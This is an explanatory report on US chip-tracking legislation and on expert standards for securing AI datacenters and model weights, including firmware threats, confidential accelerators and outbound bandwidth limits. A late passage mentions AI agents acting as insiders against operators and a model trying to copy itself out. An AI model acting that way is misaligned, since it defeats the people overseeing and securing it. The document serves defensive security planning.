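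The bill has gone through several versions. The Senate version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would give exporters 180 days to add location verification and require them to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Text from the House Rules Committee (2025) gives the department up to a year to impose the location requirement and says the technology must be feasible on the day the law takes effect. Both deadlines are shorter than the 18 months to four years that CNAS expected chip firms to need for full on-chip mechanisms, so companies would probably have to use features that chips already have.

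The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three acceptable methods and lets the Commerce Secretary approve others. They might not need any chip feature.

| Method | What it depends on | Role of firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Regular on-site audits or inventories | Inspectors' access to the buyer's datacenter | None |
| Regular certification by a US-based company that controls the chips | The company's records and honesty | None |
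| Timed replies to a trusted server | The chip's signing key and the software or firmware that answers | Direct |

The Commerce Department would therefore mostly decide how much the law depends on firmware. An audit finds a missing chip only when inspectors visit, while timed replies could reveal a move within a day, but only if they are trustworthy.

By December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office in July, predicted that it would join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill's supporters needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package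 would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that lawmakers had backed the package.

A scandal at NVIDIA helped the bills along. On the day Scott gave his approval, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

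A location check wouldn't detect a problem if a Chinese company rented a chip that never left Malaysia. The Commerce Department has also acted on this gap, without waiting for Congress. Since 19 November, foreign datacenters have needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That is about 760 H100s, if the points are the measure that US chip controls have used since 2023. Datacenters already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

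### What supporters and opponents say about tracking

Supporters argue that export controls cannot work if nobody knows where the chips go. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and an investigation into chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that were found inside a Huawei processor. Location checks on finished AI chips might have helped in the first case but not in the second, where the chips became parts of another company's product. Huang told senators that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

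Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an article for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office, senators who support the bill conceded that "no tool is foolproof". Imperfection is a bigger problem for a lock than for tracking, because a check that catches half of the diverted chips still makes smuggling riskier, while a lock that half of the owners can open is much less effective.

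The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes NVIDIA, wrote in March that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the report. NVIDIA's requirement for foreign neoclouds, two and a half weeks later, suggests that it considers some form of tracking feasible.

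Cost and delay are a more lasting objection. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia complains that honest buyers now face an entirely new layer of checks, though he would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get chips.

### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function, and NVIDIA denied that it did.

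The suspicion that the H20 contains a kill switch is hard to dispel while NVIDIA alone signs the firmware that its GPUs accept. NVIDIA could also, in principle, sign new firmware that limits a chip, although the owner would have to install it. American proposals for kill switches made it reasonable for China to ask about the H20, even if the chip had none.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA argued that a built-in off switch is a single point of failure that hackers would try to capture, and that the discovery of one would destroy trust in American technology. NVIDIA GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as datacenters, so the damage could be widespread.

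Attacks on management firmware support part of this argument. A BMC already allows remote control of a server, and the attackers behind iLOBleed used one to erase disks repeatedly. An off switch controlled by a vendor or government would be worse in one respect, because a single stolen key might work on chips belonging to thousands of owners.

NVIDIA's historical example, the Clipper chip, fits less well. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let strangers read anyone's messages. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will bypass a built-in control than that outsiders will take it over.

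Supporters of location checks reply that a mechanism can report a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. If someone breaks a reporting mechanism, the regulator may receive false locations and the owner's data may leak, but the chips keep working. O'Gara and colleagues treat location verification and licensing as separate mechanisms partly for this reason. NVIDIA's argument also allows for reporting, since the company objects to hardwired controls but accepts optional software that the user controls. Under its new requirement, however, the software is hardly optional for a neocloud that has to run it to get chips.

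A reporting agent still adds some risk. It runs on the host of every server it monitors, and on servers without confidential computing the host can read the model weights. Anyone who tampered with the agent's updates might therefore gain access to the weights as well as the agent's reports. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it does, but they have to check again whenever it changes.

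Opponents also have reason to doubt that reporting would remain the only function. Foster's original plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting. The Senate bill includes a later phase of stronger protections. O'Gara and colleagues themselves mention that reliable location data could allow someone to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. A law could partly address this by forbidding any disabling function, but foreign buyers would have to trust Congress not to change it.

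Reporting alone also leaves enforcement to people. A regulator would have to inspect the site, prosecute the seller or have NVIDIA refuse further sales. These measures can work against a company that wants more chips, as with paid activation, but they have much less effect on a buyer who already has enough.

### How far gaming cards are a guide

Enforcing a usage limit is probably easier on a datacenter chip than the failure of the mining limit suggests. An H100 has secure boot and a unique secret key, and NVIDIA would have far more reason to repair a failed export control than a failed mining limit. Miners who bypassed the limit still bought NVIDIA's cards, while smuggling has brought the company investigations and hearings. Datacenters are also fewer and easier to inspect than millions of home computers.

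NVIDIA's accidental release is more relevant, because stronger technical protections would not have prevented it. A chip that accepts any file its maker signs will also accept signed files released by mistake, and owners can keep those files after the maker withdraws them.

Datacenter GPUs already contain counters that record how much computing they do, and a regulator could use these as a cheap meter. Ansari rates this approach the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile owner, because the counters were meant for debugging and firmware gives access to them. Ansari recommends them only for domestic rules that cloud providers are willing to follow.

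A state or a large firm could hire specialists to remove a limit, and it would have no reason to tell anyone. NVIDIA learned that its mining limit had failed because NiceHash advertised the fact. If a government secretly removed a limit from its own chips, the manufacturer would not know there was something to fix.

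## What experts and draft standards say a secure AI datacenter needs

Earlier chip limits have been tested against the chips' owners, but nobody has comparable evidence on what would protect an AI datacenter from a determined state. The best available guide is expert judgement, which researchers and standards bodies have been collecting since 2024. Experts largely agree that management firmware should be kept on a separate network, updated quickly and checked against a root of trust. Against the most capable attackers, some would also have the accelerators protect the weights instead of relying on the server, and would physically limit outgoing traffic so that copying the weights out of the building would take months or years.

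### RAND's interviews and what each level requires

Most of this work starts from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six security experts from industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The interviewees estimated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each attack method and discussed the estimates in workshops.

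RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers had more than about a 20% chance of succeeding with the method that defence counters, and adjusted the lists after further consultation. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND offers the lists as guidance, not a standard.

| Level | Main requirements for hardware and firmware |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Recent devices with a root of trust; updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
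| SL2 | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware and microcode |
| SL3 | Critical updates on production systems within seven days, including firmware; frequent comparison of security software with a protected reference copy; no sharing of machines that hold weights |
| SL4 | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack; source-code audits of all hardware; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
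| SL5 | Mathematical proof that key hardware components work correctly; hardware built in-house or by exceptionally well-vetted suppliers; weights kept on an isolated network or inside sealed devices |

RAND's update deadlines cover only installing a fix, not the months server makers may take to prepare it. An operator could therefore meet the SL3 deadline every time and still run firmware with a publicly known flaw.

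RAND's rule on independent layers of defence affects the BMC, although none of these requirements is specific to it. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each must hold even if all the others fail, and testers examine each one separately. An isolated management network with unpatched controllers behind it would count as only one layer, because an intruder who got into the network could take over the controllers.

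At SL4 and above, RAND advises developers not to trust software or general-purpose hardware at the points most critical to security. It calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in hardware auditing. An AI company could not close that gap alone, since it would need the chip makers' source code.

### Government guidance on management firmware

The NSA and CISA's 2023 information sheet is the most specific about BMCs. The agencies wrote it for server owners in general and did not set out the evidence behind each recommendation. They advise owners to replace default passwords, put BMCs on an isolated part of the network, follow the manufacturer's security settings, and check regularly for BMC updates, which arrive separately from most other software. They also recommend monitoring the firmware for unexpected changes and moving sensitive work to machines that can check their BMC firmware.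 They advise protecting even unused BMCs, because someone may connect them later.

NIST's draft on AI datacenters, SP 800-239, is much broader but gives less advice on what to do. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft identifies how AI datacenters differ from supercomputers, building on NIST's earlier supercomputer security work, which government agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities helped develop. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and took public comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specifically for AI datacenter security, so they intend the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

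Experts and draft standards rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI datacenters face, and describe two ways for an attacker to reach the host's start-up firmware: taking over the baseboard management controller (BMC) or renting the whole machine. Since a paying customer can be the attacker, a provider needs to check firmware between customers as well as after a suspected break-in.

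In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and zero-trust access rules, but do not say how to secure a BMC or how often to check its firmware. They describe a root of trust as effective against attacks on start-up firmware. This is true when attackers alter the firmware, but not when they exploit flaws in approved firmware, such as the one in EDK II.

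Guo and Tomlinson deliberately leave buildings, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain to another NIST project. They also suggest that continuous reporting on security and compliance could build trust among "users, operators, and exporters". Exporters would need such reports to show that chips sold abroad are being used as agreed, but the draft does not say how to prevent operators from falsifying them.

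### Requirements and audits from the Open Compute Project

In 2023 the Open Compute Project, the industry group behind the first version of Caliptra, launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) to help buyers judge product security. Under the program, approved outside reviewers examine a product's hardware and firmware and publish a report. Reviewers looked for flaws, but S.A.F.E. gave them no list of features that a secure device must have, so each buyer had to decide whether the findings were acceptable.

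In January 2026 the group published such a list, S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) 1.0. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* summarises the requirements, several of which address weaknesses that researchers have found in management firmware:

- Firmware must carry signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers.
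- Rollback protection is mandatory.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result through the SPDM protocol.
- Servers need a dedicated root of trust for secure boot and updates, preferably Caliptra.
- The root of trust must resist attempts to cause errors in it, for example by disturbing its power supply, or to infer its secrets from physical signals.

A common set of requirements, including the firmware rules, applies to every product. Servers, accelerators, network equipment and disks each have additional requirements.

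If a device misses a S.O.L.I.D. requirement, the S.A.F.E. reviewer records whether it is still secure and explains why, rather than giving it a pass or fail. This lets manufacturers use other sound designs, but buyers have to read the report instead of relying on the label.

The requirements will help most with products still being designed. They will do little for servers already in use, because adding a root of trust to a finished chip is expensive at best and sometimes impossible. The article promotes a S.A.F.E. review service sold by the test-equipment company Keysight, so its prediction that the two schemes could become the default for corporate buyers is partly a sales pitch. But published reviews would give an AI company or a regulator something to check besides the manufacturer's assurances.

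### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the most ambitious document, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make RAND's highest security level achievable. Over nine months they held workshops and did research with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and datacenter operators, about 100 people in all. A second group of industry security leaders advised on direction.

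The named contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Others run companies that sell roots of trust or confidential computing, and would gain from a standard that requires these products. The contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

Version 0.1 has 43 controls in ten groups. Nearly all are existing entries in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, with SL5 requirements added. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new chips, buildings and vetting programmes, and relies on existing government standards for the rest. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

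Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Their main example of a target is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get most of the value of its best model from using it internally, so it could accept restrictions that would be unworkable for a public chatbot.

In their design, the company's AI work runs on a network with no outside connection. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility and may run only tested and signed code. Staff may not write and run code interactively there. When an AI model designs experiments, the code for those experiments runs in confined environments outside the enclaves.

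None of the 43 controls is specifically about the BMC. The draft defers to other standards for start-up checks on non-accelerator parts of the server. This is partly because it focuses on long lead times, and partly because its design assumes that an attacker may already control the host.

### Accelerators that protect weights from their own host

Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator would protect the weights without the host's help:

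1. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware to the system that holds the weights, using a key built into the chip.
2. The weights arrive encrypted and pass through the host in that form.
3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights there.
4. It runs only signed code, and encrypts anything it sends to other accelerators.
5. It encrypts the data again before the host regains access.

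An intruder who controlled the BMC and the host should then be unable to read the weights. The weights' secrecy would depend instead on the accelerator's firmware, which carries out all the other protections. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require accelerators to reject firmware the manufacturer has not signed, even if someone fully controls the host. The manufacturer's signing key would remain a critical secret, as it is for attestation today.

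Even with signed code, a hostile host might extract data by running several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that nobody intended. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two defences. One is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large programs that reviewers have checked for leaks. The second defence does not need the chip maker's cooperation but may be more complicated for the AI company.

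Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected area in the host's processor rather than on the GPU itself, and researchers have defeated this kind of protection in laboratories. Commercial designs also leave physical attacks out of scope, and current ones have no defence against composition attacks.

Confidential computing on Blackwell is still a large improvement over an unprotected server, but the SL5 draft covers attackers with the resources to look for a flaw in the processor or open the machine.

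An AI company can't fix this with a software update. The draft says customers have to agree on security features with chip makers before the design goes to the factory, then test a sample of the delivered chips. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

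A regulator could use some of the same features, particularly the built-in identity and signed reports. But in the SL5 design, the company running the datacenter decides which workloads to approve, so a company that wanted to train a forbidden model could approve the training itself.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are very large, while much of a model's legitimate output, such as text, is small. An operator can therefore limit the bandwidth out of the datacenter so that normal output gets through but copying out the weights would take impractically long.

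Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could send them out in 200 seconds over a link that carries 10 gigabytes a second, but would need about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower link would give the operator weeks instead of minutes to notice the transfer and stop it.

This defence works even if the server's firmware is compromised, because a cable or simple device outside the server sets the limit. An intruder who controls the BMC, the host and even the accelerators still can't send data any faster. The operator only has to trust the limiting device and know about every route out of the protected area. BMCs have their own connections, so a limit on the main network alone would leave the management network unlimited. RAND's SL4 rule therefore applies to all connections combined.

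Twenty-three days may still be too short to stop a state that is willing to wait. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting outbound data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 3 kilobytes a second.

However, a thief may not need every byte. RAND says models often still work well when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, and that stealing perhaps a quarter of some models could be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. If the 2-terabyte model uses 16 bits for each weight, a 4-bit version takes up 500 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 125 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises operators to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the full set.

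| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 TB | Reduced copy of 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a second | 200 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's SL5 maximum for an isolated network) | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| 100 GB a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 15 months |

The SL5 maximum is looser than the SL4 example for a model of this size, but SL5 also includes the SL4 measures. Transfers out of the isolated network should be rare, and several people must approve each one.

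Such tight limits would make it hard to run a public service. At about 4 bytes a token, 3 kilobytes a second carries fewer than 800 tokens a second for all users together. For public services at SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights and run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. The SL5 draft suggests ways to work within a narrow connection, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or summarising experimental results inside the enclave.

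Training across several sites would suffer most. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links datacenters in different places with dedicated fibre to train one model across them. The SL5 draft would prohibit direct network connections between weight enclaves and require staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make distributed training infeasible. They mention that some kinds of training might be synchronised once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative.

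RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to it. The SL5 draft requires limits but leaves the exact rates open.

A bandwidth limit also can't protect small secrets. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, so someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from elsewhere could receive the key over even the slowest link. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak some of the research methods behind a model, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A rival with those methods and enough chips might not need the weights.

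### Measures for now and measures that take years

Operators can follow most of the advice on management firmware with the equipment they have. They can replace default passwords, install updates, store logs outside the BMC, and put BMCs on a separate network, which some AI clouds had failed to do. Cloud providers can also compare firmware with the manufacturer's reference copy before giving a machine to the next customer, though this takes staff time and keeps servers out of use for longer. The check is more reliable on servers whose root of trust can measure the BMC.

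Operators could take some stronger measures soon, but these would disrupt work. An operator can install a slower connection quickly, but must first reorganise its software so that the remaining traffic fits within the lower capacity. An AI company can also turn on confidential computing where its chips support it.

Chips and buildings have the longest lead times. The SL5 draft requires facilities based on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These facilities have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against radio signals, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. The equipment racks that process the weights need their own shielding. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to build most of this in from the start because it is hard to add later.

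In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, similarly warned that companies might be unable to retrofit datacenters they were already building to withstand attacks by a state. They interviewed people with experience in intelligence, special forces, datacenter construction and AI companies. In one of their examples, an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Most of the interviewees are unnamed, so outsiders can't check the claims, and this example concerns sabotage, not theft.

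SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that some of RAND's measures could take five years to put in place, until 2029, which is the later end of the SL5 Task Force's target. The task force needs suitable chips only for the enclaves that hold the most sensitive models, which is easier than replacing a company's whole stock. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities.

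In a talk called *Security*, the task force's lead estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Companies don't publish enough information to check this. If the estimate is right, most companies are still working on levels where RAND asks for prompt firmware updates but not special chips.

### Costs and disagreements

The SL5 draft does not estimate its financial cost, but RAND gives some idea of the staff required. It recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-run hacking groups.

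Lost productivity may matter more to an AI company than salaries. Under one of RAND's SL3 options, researchers could run any code on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month. At SL4, the security team could veto product decisions. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about measures like these, which slow research or hinder collaboration, and estimates of their drawbacks and benefits varied widely.

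Sources also disagree about who should vet staff. The SL5 draft sets out five levels of background checks and monitoring. Only people at the highest level could enter secure areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to counter a state, because companies lack a government's legal powers and information. They ask whether companies would need government help, such as classified contracts or new laws.

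### Insiders and ordinary software

RAND's interviewees generally agreed that company insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee with permission to copy the weights can steal them without exploiting a firmware flaw. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, and SL2's measures are not designed to stop them. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, 50 use them on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them with limited output. Some interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

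Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents working inside a datacenter can act as insiders. An agent may have legitimate access to code, data and management tools, and someone could manipulate it, or it could act against its operator's wishes. The SL5 draft includes the possibility that a model might try to copy itself out, but it has no measures specifically for that yet.

Ordinary software and accounts are the other common weak point. RAND's advice for SL2 prioritizes email security, passwords and two-factor authentication. Many of its interviewees independently stressed that AI companies need sound, modern security before anything more advanced. The tests of AI clouds support this, since the worst break-in went through outdated cluster software and did not involve the BMC.

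RAND recommends completing most of one security level before spending heavily on the next. It makes an exception for companies that need to climb several levels within a few years, and advises them to start the slow measures while they finish the basic ones. A company that waited until its passwords and software were in order before talking to chip makers could find that its next generation of accelerators had already been designed.

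Some measures, such as a limit on outgoing data, slow both insiders and intruders who have taken over firmware, such as a BMC's. But requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights stops a dishonest employee only if nobody can bypass the approval system by taking over the server it runs on.
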